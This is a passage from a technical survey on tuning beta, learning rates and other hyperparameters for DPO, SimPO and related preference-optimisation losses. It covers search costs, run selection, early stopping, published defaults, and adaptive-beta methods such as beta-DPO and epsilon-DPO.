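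The two sweeps also differed in range. Hiss and colleagues varied beta by a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings, and gained an average of 1.5 points of pass@1 per doubling. Feng and Yang covered only 2.3 doublings, but at the same rate they would still have seen a change of about 3.5 points, so the shorter range alone does not explain their flat result. The task and the starting point probably matter more.

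### Best values that move

In 2024, Hugging Face made an early attempt to map the effect of beta. *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms* covered DPO, IPO and KTO, a loss based on a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. The sweep used two combinations of model and dataset and kept the learning rate fixed. It tested beta from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and also at 0.01 because a value that small had worked in some configurations, for a total of 60 runs.

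Evenly spaced values are a poor choice for a setting whose useful values span orders of magnitude. Nine of the ten values lie within a factor of nine of each other, and none lie between 0.01 and 0.1 or below 0.01, where later results suggest much of the interesting range is.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) reported those results in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tuned eight losses on several models and trained each in the same two stages, with SFT first. In most cases they searched at least six values of beta and several learning rates. The best settings for DPO and SimPO are below, with learning rates in millionths.

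| Model and data | DPO beta | DPO learning rate | SimPO beta | SimPO learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.3 |

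DPO's best beta varies by a factor of 33, and four of its six values fall between the points on Hugging Face's grid. Answer length may explain some of this variation, because DPO sums log-probabilities and short summaries need a larger beta than long answers. Length can't explain all of it, because SimPO averages over tokens and its best beta still varies by a factor of 40.

The best learning rate also differed between models. For DPO on UltraFeedback, it was the highest value tried for Llama 3.1 8B and the lowest for Mistral 7B, even though the two models are similar in size and had the same training data. The same was true for IPO. On the Llama models, results for both losses got steadily worse as the learning rate fell from 1 millionth to 0.5 millionths, so the researchers didn't try 0.3 millionths on those models.

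Some of these shifts may be noise. On the summaries, nearly every method won more than 90% of its comparisons, and when results differ that little, which beta ranks first can be due to chance. For SimPO on the mathematics data, the best ratio of gamma to beta was 0.8 for the 7B model and 0.05 for the 14B model, but Gorbatovski and colleagues tried ratios below 0.1 only on the 14B model. The 7B model did perform better at 0.8 than at 0.1, so the best ratio probably does differ between the two models, but it is hard to say by how much.

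### How far the methods differ once tuned

Careful tuning removed many of the differences between losses. On the Reddit summaries, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, and the eighth, ASFT, reached 87.2%. The comparison used 500 summaries, which gives a sampling error of about 1.2 points, so the top seven are practically tied.

Gorbatovski and colleagues found a clearer pattern on Llama 3.1 8B. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise losses, which separately raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score. The table shows win rates on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts that uses a judge model, with confidence intervals of about two points either way.

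| Pairwise loss | Win rate | Pointwise loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT | 13.5% |

To check that this pattern did not come from single lucky runs, they also averaged the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates of each loss's three best configurations. Every pairwise loss still scored higher than every pointwise one. More comparisons between methods should include this check, since it needs no extra runs once the grid search is complete.

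The claim that all the methods perform about the same as DPO or worse after tuning is a little too strong. On Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 22.3% on ArenaHard and IPO scored 15.9%, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. IPO was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval 2, so even among tuned pairwise losses, the ranking can depend on the benchmark.

Tuning could change results by much more than these differences. ORPO and ASFT originally had no beta, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On the summaries, the gains were 7.0 and 43.4 points. Most of the gap on summaries between ASFT at its original setting and a tuned DPO came from not tuning beta. Someone who compared the two would have concluded that ASFT hardly works for summarising.

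### Which setting matters most

SimPO's developers call the learning rate the most critical setting. They warn that a high one, such as 1e-5, can make the model produce incoherent or endlessly repetitive text, and they expect only a modest gain from tuning gamma. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, likewise found that the ratio of gamma to beta had little effect on the final model. They fixed the ratio at 0.3 and tuned the learning rate and beta for every dataset, because they considered SimPO's training unstable. Fan and colleagues, however, think gamma is decisive on low-gap data. Hiss and colleagues found that DPO needed a high beta, probably because their labels were noisy.

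These researchers did not search the same ranges.

| Source | Conclusion | Learning rates in millionths | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO's developers | Learning rate matters most, gamma gives a modest gain | 0.3 to 1 advised, 10 harmful | 2 to 10 |
| *Dr. SoW* | Gamma/beta matters little | 0.5 to 1 | 10 to 18 |
| Hiss and colleagues | Beta matters a great deal | 5 | 0.1 to 5 |
| Feng and Yang | Neither beta nor the learning rate matters much | 5 to 20 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

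Almost any setting appears to matter more when it is tested over a wider range. Gamma is a good example. In the low-gap experiment by Fan and colleagues, a target lead of 1.5 did little harm, but 3 ruined the model. Anyone who stays between 0.25 and 0.4, as SimPO's developers advise, will probably conclude that gamma hardly matters. Someone who sets gamma without looking at beta can easily end up with an impossible target and conclude that gamma matters a great deal.

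The learning rate's reputation may partly have the same origin. The harmful value of 10 millionths is ten times the highest that SimPO's developers recommend. Ahrabian and colleagues tested learning rates of 10 and 20 millionths and still found SimPO the most robust of their three methods. However, they used a different model and a larger batch size than most SimPO runs, and either difference could change which learning rates are safe.

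The settings also interact. A sweep over beta partly measures the effect of the learning rate under plain SGD, and partly measures the effect of the margin in SimPO if gamma is held fixed. The *Dr. SoW* experiments separated the effect of beta from that of the margin by fixing the ratio of gamma to beta.

How much damage a bad hyperparameter value can do depends on the model and the data. A converged classifier with clean labels gains or loses little from another round of training on the same labels. A base model trained on unreliable preference pairs can lose half its accuracy, and the best beta may be one that keeps it from learning much from those pairs. That would fit the arithmetic sweep, where training with the highest betas left pass@8 almost unchanged.

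In some experiments, the labels affected results more than any setting did within a sensible range. The *Dr. SoW* team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO on the same prompts and sampled answers, but varied how they chose the preferred answer. The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% before training to 23.3% with the weakest labelling method, 39.9% with a better one and 55.2% with a strong reward model, even though the team tuned beta and the learning rate separately for each dataset. Hiss and colleagues found a smaller effect on GSM8K. DPO raised the model's accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5% when a stronger model judged the pairs, but only to 69.3% when the model judged its own.

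## What a search costs and how to spend a limited budget

The best settings change from model to model, so practitioners usually have to search for them. Without a search, they risk training a much worse model. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with many combinations of learning rate and beta. The best resulting model would beat the worst in about 84% of direct comparisons, and the worst combinations scored below the SFT model that training started from.

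The table shows the search ranges that Meng and colleagues list for SimPO and some competing methods. R-DPO adds a hyperparameter, alpha, to DPO to counteract length bias. The run counts include the search over four learning rates between 3e-7 and 1e-6.

| Method | Values searched | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | beta 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 12 |
| CPO | beta 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, with lambda fixed at 1 | 12 |
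| IPO | tau 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 16 |
| ORPO | lambda 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 | 16 |
| R-DPO | beta 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and alpha 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 48 |
| SimPO | beta 2, 2.5 and gamma 0.3, 0.5, 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 48 |

Meng and colleagues chose the batch size and the number of epochs in preliminary experiments and then fixed them. Including three values of each in the grid would have increased SimPO's runs from 48 to 432.

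In their conference slides, Meng and colleagues report that training Gemma-2-9B on about 50,000 pairs took 16 H100 GPU-hours. At that rate, and assuming a DPO run uses the same amount of compute, the searches would require the following totals.

| Search | Runs | GPU-hours | Days on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO grid | 12 | 192 | 1 |
| SimPO grid | 48 | 768 | 4 |
| SimPO grid with five SFT weights | 240 | 3,840 | 20 |

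Training on larger datasets takes more compute. Mahadik and colleagues needed about 19 GPU-hours per DPO run for Qwen3-8B on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, but about 105 on the 259,000 pairs of Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the preference data from Olmo 3. A 48-run grid on the larger dataset would take about 5,000 GPU-hours.

Each trained model must then write answers for a judge to grade. AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard together have 1,385 prompts, so 48 models produce about 66,000 answers. Evaluation took 29% of the 11,849 GPU-hours that Mahadik and colleagues used, largely because they scored around ten checkpoints per run with two judge models. For the 8B model, that is 1 to 3 GPU-hours per checkpoint. Judging only the final models of a SimPO grid would add roughly 50 to 150 GPU-hours, or incur fees if the judge is a commercial model.

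Ahrabian and colleagues used roughly 86,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to two weeks on their whole cluster of 256 A100s. They were sweeping three methods for research, over ranges wide enough to show where each one fails. No practitioner tuning a single model would need that much compute.

### Which signal can choose between runs

A search would be simpler and take fewer resources if we could identify the best configuration from a number in the training log. The DPO loss can't be used this way because its values aren't comparable across beta. To measure how well the loss works for selection anyway, Mahadik and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen3 with 10 to 18 configurations each and scored every choice by its regret, which is 0 for the best configuration and 1 for the worst. Choosing the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat benchmarks, while a random choice would average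 0.5 if scores were evenly spread.

Even among runs with the same beta, a low loss did not reliably predict a high overall benchmark score. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on model size, where 1 means that ordering the runs from lowest to highest loss matches ordering them from highest to lowest score, and −1 means that one ordering reverses the other.

In an earlier experiment, the same researchers used an algorithm to search for the hyperparameters that minimised validation loss, with 20 runs per model. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the algorithm's choice ranked 16th of 18 on the chat benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, its choice ranked 16th of 19 on chat but first on static benchmarks, which have fixed correct answers.

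Reward accuracy, the share of pairs where the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, doesn't depend on the scale of beta. Among runs with the same beta, it ranked learning rates almost perfectly on the two smallest models, but its correlations on the three larger models were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11.

The reward margin is no safer than the loss, because it is normally the average of beta × Delta and so also changes with beta even when the policy stays the same. *Capability Traps in DPO* (ICML 2026) reports that in one of three open models, logic ability fell sharply as the margin rose. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026), which appears to be an earlier version of that paper, reports a correlation of −0.91 between the margin and the logic score for LLaMA-2-7B across 13 values of beta.

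That figure calls for some caution because the logic test had only three questions, and each run made 200 updates with a batch size of four. Pollanen describes LLaMA-2's logic as "frozen" across the sweep, so the correlation may reflect small changes. The correlation for Mistral-7B was 0.27. The margin therefore looks like an unreliable guide to logic ability, but these results don't show that a high margin generally harms it.

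Both versions also report that training order matters. This affects the search budget because continuing an existing run at a new beta would take less compute than starting again. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B for 200 steps at beta 0.01 and compared it with a model trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the logic score averaged 0.29 for the first model and −0.12 for the second, which also did worse on formatting. Pollanen concludes that the higher beta did lasting damage. But the second model had twice as much training, and without a run of 400 steps at 0.01, the extra steps could equally be the cause. *Capability Traps in DPO* reports the lasting damage in mathematics and formatting instead. Under either explanation, a continued run can't replace a fresh one, so each configuration should start from the same SFT checkpoint.

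Judging sampled answers works better. Mahadik and colleagues found that the configuration rankings from four chat benchmarks were broadly similar, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.84 depending on model size. For seven static benchmarks, the averages ranged from −0.10 to 0.27. Two judge models produced nearly the same overall chat ranking at every size except the smallest, where their rankings tended to disagree.

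A single chat benchmark can still mislead. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 ranked the configurations in roughly the opposite order to the other three benchmarks, which agreed closely with each other. The cause is unclear. Many published comparisons of these losses rely mainly on AlpacaEval 2.

The best settings for chat quality can also differ from the best settings for other abilities. After users complained that SimPO models had become worse at mathematics, Meng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at three learning rates.

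| Learning rate in millionths | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SimPO training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 0.4 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 0.5 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 1 | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

A search guided only by AlpacaEval 2 would pick the last row and lose 21 points on mathematics. The middle learning rate looks better for most uses. Gemma-2-9B kept nearly all its mathematical ability at every learning rate tried, so the trade-off doesn't apply to every model.

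### How unequal search distorts comparisons

SimPO's search had 48 runs and DPO's had 12, which gave SimPO an advantage because luck raises the best score more in a larger search. If the two methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of one point, the best of 48 runs would average about 2.2 points above the true level and the best of 12 about 1.6, so SimPO would seem 0.6 points better. The best of 240 runs would average 2.8 points above the true level.

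The distortion is worst when researchers tune their new method but run the baseline only once at its default settings, a practice that Ahrabian and colleagues criticise. A single run's score is not inflated on average, so a 48-run search gives the new method a 2.2-point lead from luck alone, on top of any real improvement from tuning.

One point is a reasonable estimate of the noise in AlpacaEval 2. Meng and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.4 points, though these don't include the variation from retraining a model. If the total noise were 2.5 points, the gap between 48 and 12 runs would grow to 1.5 points. The gap would shrink if only a few configurations had a real chance of winning, because the others would be unlikely to score highest by luck.

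SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points in the four main setups, which is too much for this kind of luck to explain. R-DPO is a useful control because its grid also had 48 runs, and SimPO beat it by 3.6 to 4.8 points.

A grid's range can also make a comparison unfair. DPO's lowest beta in that comparison was 0.01. In *Pre-DPO* (2025), Pan, Shen and colleagues searched down to 0.005 and found that value best for both base models they had trained with SFT. The best values Gorbatovski and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the same dataset were also 0.005 or lower. A lower beta may therefore have made the original DPO baselines stronger.

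SimPO's grid was probably too narrow as well. Pan and colleagues reused its values and found that the highest beta, 2.5, worked best on all four of their models. SimPO's developers later used a beta of 10 and a gamma of 3, both outside the published ranges. In Pan and colleagues' searches, SimPO led DPO by 2.6 and 9.9 points on the two base models but trailed by 2.5 and 0.5 points on the two instruct models.

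Giving each method the same number of runs makes the effect of luck more equal across methods but doesn't remove it from the reported scores. Researchers can remove most of it by retraining each winning configuration with new seeds and scoring it on prompts that weren't used in the search. A few extra runs are enough, because only the winning configurations need to be retrained.

### Narrower grids and tuning in stages

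The simplest way to reduce compute is to search a smaller grid. Meng and colleagues suggest trying three learning rates and three ratios of gamma to beta. That makes nine runs for each value of beta, or 144 GPU-hours at the Gemma-2 rate. They report no test of whether this grid finds settings as good as the full grid does. Of the five best SimPO settings in the earlier table, only one has a ratio within the suggested range of 0.25 to 0.4. That range may suit a beta near 10 better than the smaller betas used in the other four settings.

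Pan and colleagues kept the wider ranges but searched them in two stages. They first fixed the learning rate at 6e-7 and tried every value of beta, or every pair of beta and gamma for SimPO. They then tried four other learning rates with each of the two best settings.

| Method | First stage | Second stage | Total | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7 | 8 | 15 | 35 |
| SimPO | 12 | 8 | 20 | 60 |

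At 16 GPU-hours per run, the staged search for SimPO would take 320 GPU-hours instead of 960. It finds the best configuration in the grid only if the best beta and gamma at the first learning rate are still good at the final one. Pan and colleagues didn't check this against a full grid, and their results give some reason to doubt it. The second stage moved the learning rate away from 6e-7 in 13 of their 16 final configurations, and in nine it ended at 1e-6, the highest value they tried. So they had usually chosen beta at a learning rate that turned out not to be the best.

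Keeping two candidates instead of one reduces this risk. A third stage that tries neighbouring values of beta at the new learning rate would also reduce it, but takes two or three more runs. Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching over both settings together.

### Random and Bayesian search

Random search draws each configuration independently from the chosen ranges. For a given number of runs, its chance of success depends only on how common good configurations are. If 10% of the search space is good enough, 16 random runs have a 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81% chance of including at least one good configuration, however many hyperparameters are being tuned.

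Bayesian search uses the results so far to decide what to try next. One version, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), compares the settings that gave good and bad results and proposes values typical of the good ones. Another, conformalised quantile regression (CQR), predicts the score of an untried configuration and the uncertainty of that prediction.

Mahadik and colleagues compared these methods in simulations. They fitted four statistical models to their DPO results to estimate scores for configurations between the grid points. With a budget of about 16 full runs, CQR was the only method that clearly beat random search under all four models. Its average gain was between 0.08 and 0.16, on a scale where random search scored about 1 and a typical configuration scored 0. With about two runs, no method beat random search because there were too few results to learn from.

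These gains are modest, and they come from interpolated scores instead of new training runs. Bayesian search seems worth using when the software already supports it. Someone with fewer than ten runs will probably lose little by choosing configurations at random.

### Stopping weak runs early

Early stopping saves more. A search can train every configuration part of the way, judge the results and finish only the promising ones. If 48 runs stop at 30% and the best 12 continue to the end, training costs

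48 × 0.3 + 12 × 0.7 = 22.8 full runs

or about 365 GPU-hours instead of 768. The search then needs 60 evaluations instead of 48.

There is fairly good evidence that early results predict final ones. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking after 30% of training with the final ranking over all their benchmarks. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.90 for the four smaller Qwen3 models and 0.63 for the 14B model. For Qwen3-4B, the leader at 30% also finished first. On two of three Llama models, the leader at 20% did too.

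But an early leader doesn't always stay ahead. On UltraFeedback, the correlation for the 1.7B model's chat ranking was only 0.08 after 20% of training, but recovered to 0.72 by 30%. Keeping the top quarter is therefore much safer than keeping only the leader. All these runs lasted a single epoch, and longer runs may be harder to judge early. Barla and colleagues found that DPO's win rate can rise for several epochs and then fall, so a run that improves quickly may also be the first to overfit.

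The early checkpoints came from runs whose learning rate followed the decay schedule for full training. A short run with its own complete decay might produce a different ranking, so someone copying this method should set up each run at its full length and stop it early.

Algorithms can automate early stopping. ASHA repeatedly drops the weaker half of the runs, and BOHB adds Bayesian proposals to that approach. In the simulations, their gains over random search were mostly below 0.1, but under one of the statistical models they were 0.29 and 0.24 for the 14B model, where full runs use the most compute. The budgets counted only training time, so the comparison slightly favours methods that evaluate many checkpoints.

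### Trials on smaller models and datasets

Tuning on a smaller model could reduce the cost of a search, since a run on Qwen3-0.6B cost about a seventh as much as one on Qwen3-14B. Mahadik and colleagues tested how well hyperparameters chosen on a smaller model carry over to a larger one, using nine configurations that every model shared. The table shows the larger model's regret when it uses the smaller model's best configuration.

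| Tuned on | Used on | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.7B | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 1.00 |
| 0.6B | 8B | 0.29 |
| 4B | 8B | 0.22 |
| 4B | 14B | 0.78 |

The best configuration at 1.7B was nearly the worst at 4B, while the one chosen at 0.6B did tolerably at 8B. On chat benchmarks, rankings from the two smallest models were similar to each other but opposite to those from the three larger ones. Rankings also didn't match reliably between models of similar size from different families. With only nine configurations and one seed each, some of these reversals may be noise, but the results don't support copying a small model's best values.

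A search on a small model may still suggest roughly which learning rates to try on a larger one. The best learning rate for chat was 8e-6 at 0.6B, 4e-6 at 1.7B and 4e-7 for the three larger models. For the 4B and 8B models, 4e-7 was the lowest value tested, so the true best may be lower.

Reusing hyperparameters across datasets worked well only for the smallest model. The best configuration from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, when used on UltraFeedback, had a regret of 0 at 0.6B and 0.25 at 1.7B, but 0.67 at 4B and 1.00 at both 8B and 14B. The UltraFeedback runs always did best at the highest learning rate in the grid, possibly because they made only 469 updates, compared with 2,031 on Dolci, and so needed larger steps.

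That possibility is a problem for anyone who tunes on a subset of the data, because a subset also means fewer updates. Some recipes adjust for dataset size. For example, *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) uses higher learning rates and three epochs for 100 pairs, and lower rates and one epoch for 10,000. We lack direct evidence that values chosen on a subset suit the full dataset, so stopping a full-data run partway is the better-supported way to save the same amount of compute.

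### Published defaults

The cheapest option is to copy a published value, but the values disagree.

| Source | Loss | Beta | Learning rate in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | DPO | start at 0.1 | 1 to 10 |
| Amazon's SageMaker guide | DPO | 0.01 in the example, 0.001 to 0.1 allowed | 10 in the example |
| *Residual-based Model Steering* | DPO | 0.1, or 0.2 for 10,000 pairs | lower for more data |
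| PyTorch | SimPO | 2.0, typically 2.0 to 2.5 | none given |

The two commercial services differ tenfold in their suggested beta, and neither guide gives evidence that its value suits different models or datasets. Amazon's software calls the setting "adam_beta", although it is part of the DPO loss, not the Adam optimiser. Amazon's maximum of 0.1 excludes the 0.2 that the steering paper used on NVIDIA's advice. PyTorch's values match the grid in the original SimPO paper but don't include 10, which later advice suggests trying.

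In recent searches, lower values of DPO's beta have worked better. Pan and colleagues found best betas from 0.005 to 0.05 on their four models. On Dolci, a beta of 0.01, the lowest value tested, gave the best overall score for every size of Qwen3. Someone who can do only one DPO run on answers a few hundred tokens long should probably use a beta of about 0.01. For short answers or noisy labels, a higher beta may be better.

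Learning rates are harder to copy. SimPO's developers warn against a learning rate of 1e-5. Amazon's example uses that value, but it trains adapters, which usually tolerate higher learning rates than full fine-tuning does.

### One way to spend about 200 GPU-hours

At 16 GPU-hours per run, 200 GPU-hours is enough for 12 full runs. A practitioner could instead try 20 random combinations of learning rate and beta, sampling both uniformly on a logarithmic scale around published values, and pause each run at 30% of training, which takes 96 GPU-hours. Finishing the best five takes another 56, and retraining the top two with two new seeds each takes 64. The total is 216 GPU-hours, 16 over the budget.

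The first two stages need several chat benchmarks plus a test of any other ability that matters, such as mathematics. The final comparison should use new prompts. If the best setting lies at the edge of the search range, the practitioner should extend the range before paying for runs with new seeds.

Nobody has tested this plan as a whole, and the evidence for its first stage comes only from DPO. For SimPO, fixing the ratio of gamma to beta at about 0.3 would limit the search to two hyperparameters, although the best ratio for some models has been far from 0.3.

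## Adjusting beta during training

A grid search fixes beta before each run and shows only afterwards whether the value worked well. Several methods instead change beta during training. The idea predates DPO and comes from reinforcement learning, where a controller can adjust the KL penalty to keep the policy at a chosen distance from the reference model.

### Holding a target divergence

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning on human comparisons. Runs with the same penalty but different seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let beta vary:

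error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new beta = beta × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target KL is 8 and the measured KL is 10, the error is 0.25. The limit reduces it to 0.2, so beta rises by 2%. If the measured KL is 7, beta falls by 1.25%. Doubling beta takes at least 35 updates, which is a small part of a long run.

The target is easier to interpret than beta, but someone still has to choose it, and the controller has settings of its own. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control and still searched over starting coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4, discarding any run whose final KL exceeded 20. The controller in *Pixelis* (2026) also responds to the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, and it needs a target, three gains, upper and lower limits on beta, and several values for smoothing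 and warm-up. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) drops the target and adjusts the KL coefficient according to the sign of the training reward.

DPO can't use such a controller directly, because it doesn't measure KL during training. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers throughout training, and the log-probabilities already computed for the penalty also give an estimate of the KL. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, whereas the KL is an average over answers the policy itself generates. The DPO loss can't replace this estimate, since Kruzhilov found nearly equal losses in runs whose divergence differed several-fold.

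Sampling answers during a DPO run would supply the missing KL measurement, but doing so every 50 updates in a run of about 470 gives only nine readings. Under the 2% limit, these could change beta by at most 20% in total. A faster controller would still have a problem, because raising beta in DPO on single labels doesn't pull the policy back towards the reference model. In the dead zone, it makes the policy move away faster.

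The methods below avoid measuring KL. They adjust beta using the log-probabilities that DPO computes anyway.

### beta-DPO: one beta for each batch

In the experiment behind *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on low-gap and high-gap data. They used the human comparisons in Anthropic's HH dataset as the low-gap data. For the high-gap data, they kept the chosen answers but replaced each rejected answer with one written by a small model, Pythia-2.8B. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the dataset's chosen ones. Fan and colleagues reprint the win rates as numbers.

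| Beta | Low-gap data | High-gap data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 31% |

Wu, Xie and colleagues think that low-gap pairs are informative enough to justify large updates, and that a low beta on high-gap pairs leads to overfitting. Fan and colleagues attribute the pattern to beta filtering out well-separated pairs. In both columns, the best value is at the edge of the range shown, so the optimum could be outside it.

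The cause may be the source of the rejected answers rather than the size of the gap. In the high-gap data, those answers come from a model closely related to the one being trained. Making them less likely also makes the trained model's own usual output less likely, which could easily ruin that output at a low beta. Pairs with an equally large gap in quality but answers from other sources might behave differently.

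Their method treats each pair's implicit reward difference as a measure of its gap:

M = beta0 × Delta

where beta0 is the starting beta, normally 0.1. It also keeps a running average of the gap, M0, and updates it with every batch:

new M0 = 0.9 × old M0 + 0.1 × average M in the batch

A filter then keeps 80% of the batch, drawing pairs at random with weights from a bell curve centred on M0. The width of the curve is a running estimate of the standard deviation of M. Finally, the whole batch gets one beta:

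beta = beta0 × [1 + alpha × (average M − M0)]

In this example, a batch has five pairs, including the worked pair, and alpha is 0.6. Before the update, M0 is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

| Pair | Delta | M | Weight in the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked pair | 18 | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| B | 14 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| C | 12 | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| D | 20 | 2.0 | 0.24 |
| E | 36 | 3.6 | 0.00002 |

The average M is 2.0, so M0 moves to 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.1, and the standard deviation moves to about 0.53. The filter keeps four pairs and almost certainly drops E. The remaining four have an average M of 1.6, which gives

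beta = 0.1 × [1 + 0.6 × (1.6 − 1.1)] = 0.13

Without the filter, the single outlier would have raised beta to 0.154.

The higher beta only partly achieves its purpose of making the update more cautious. It lowers the worked pair's gradient weight from 0.0142 to 0.0114, but raises the weight of a pair with a Delta of zero from 0.05 to 0.065.

A more important limitation for tuning is that beta moves up and down around beta0 and never settles anywhere else, because M0 follows the average gap. If the average gap rose steadily from 0 to 2 over 2,600 batches, M0 would trail it by less than 0.01. On a dataset of only high-gap pairs, beta would therefore stay near 0.1, the value that gave the 7% win rate. The method adjusts beta for differences between batches, but the user still has to find a good beta0.

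Experiments on mixtures of the two datasets are consistent with this. The table shows win rates for DPO, beta-DPO, and a version that applies the same formula to each pair separately.

| Share of high-gap pairs | DPO | One beta per batch | One beta per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 40% | 29.2% | 34.9% | 16.8% |

Setting beta per batch helped at both ratios, but beta-DPO still lost 23 points as the share of high-gap pairs rose. Wu, Xie and colleagues attribute the failure of the per-pair version to outliers. The formula suggests that the failure comes from negative betas, which train the model towards the rejected answer. With M0 at 1.1, for example, a pair with a Delta of −18 would get a beta of −0.074. The published formula has no lower limit to prevent this, though the code may have one.

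Much of the reported gain depends on the filter.

| Model | DPO | Changing beta only | Changing beta and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 26.2% | 27.2% | 30.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 42.8% | 43.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 51.5% | 55.2% | 57.1% |

In beta-DPO, changing beta by itself added a point or less on the two smaller models. The researchers say in their conference slides that the filter makes training more stable but is not a new method, and they list automatic tuning of beta as future work. On AlpacaEval 2, beta-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.6 points for Mistral-Instruct and 2.9 for Llama-3-Instruct. Both gains are close to the benchmark's noise.

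The paper also reports sensitivity to the new settings. The method beat a fixed beta with alpha from 0.2 to 2.0, and usually did best between 0.6 and 1.0. Replacing the running average with a constant M0 gave win rates from 53.2% to 56.8% on Pythia-2.8B, compared with 57.1% for the running average. Sensitivity to the filter is less clear. The main text describes the method as insensitive to the share of pairs kept, but the appendix reports that discarding 30% works best for the largest model and 50% for the smallest, and recommends tuning the share.

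### epsilon-DPO: testing a slightly different beta

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, set beta separately for each preference pair. Their method, epsilon-DPO, estimates whether a model trained with a slightly higher or lower beta would separate the two answers more clearly.

Training extra models to find out would be far too slow, so they use a shortcut. In the DPO derivation, the best policy's log-probabilities depart from the reference model's in proportion to 1/beta, apart from a constant, so lowering beta by about 1% stretches the departure by 1%. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the stretching can be done approximately on those scores:

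logits at beta/(1 + epsilon) ≈ (1 + epsilon) × policy logits − epsilon × reference logits

logits at beta/(1 − epsilon) ≈ (1 − epsilon) × policy logits + epsilon × reference logits

For each pair, the method computes the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers under the current policy and under estimates of the policy at a lower and a higher beta. If the gap is largest at the lower beta and smallest at the higher one, the pair gets the lower beta. If the order is reversed, it gets the higher beta. Otherwise beta stays the same. After the update, the average beta over the batch becomes the new starting point.

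The current policy's gap for the worked pair is −2. Applied to whole answers, the shortcut changes this gap by epsilon × Delta, so with epsilon at 0.01 it becomes −1.82 at the lower beta and −2.18 at the higher one. The pair gets the lower beta. By this calculation the test would depend only on the sign of Delta. In practice the probabilities at each token must add up to one, which introduces a correction. For a small epsilon, the method lowers beta when

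Delta > KL summed over the tokens of the chosen answer − KL summed over the tokens of the rejected answer

The correction can change whether beta is raised or lowered. Lee and colleagues show one pair with a positive reward margin whose beta increases and another with a negative margin whose beta decreases.

On average, though, epsilon-DPO lowers beta for pairs with large margins and raises it for pairs with small ones, the opposite of beta-DPO. Lee and colleagues argue that a large margin does not reliably indicate good data. In one of their examples, a question about the singer Bessie Smith, the chosen answer contains only two Wikipedia links and the rejected one attempts a biography, yet the trained policy separates them by a very large margin. They also suspect that the per-pair version of beta-DPO failed because it gave confusing pairs too little weight. Both papers report gains over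 DPO even though their methods move beta in opposite directions, so it is hard to trust either theory about which pairs need a high beta.

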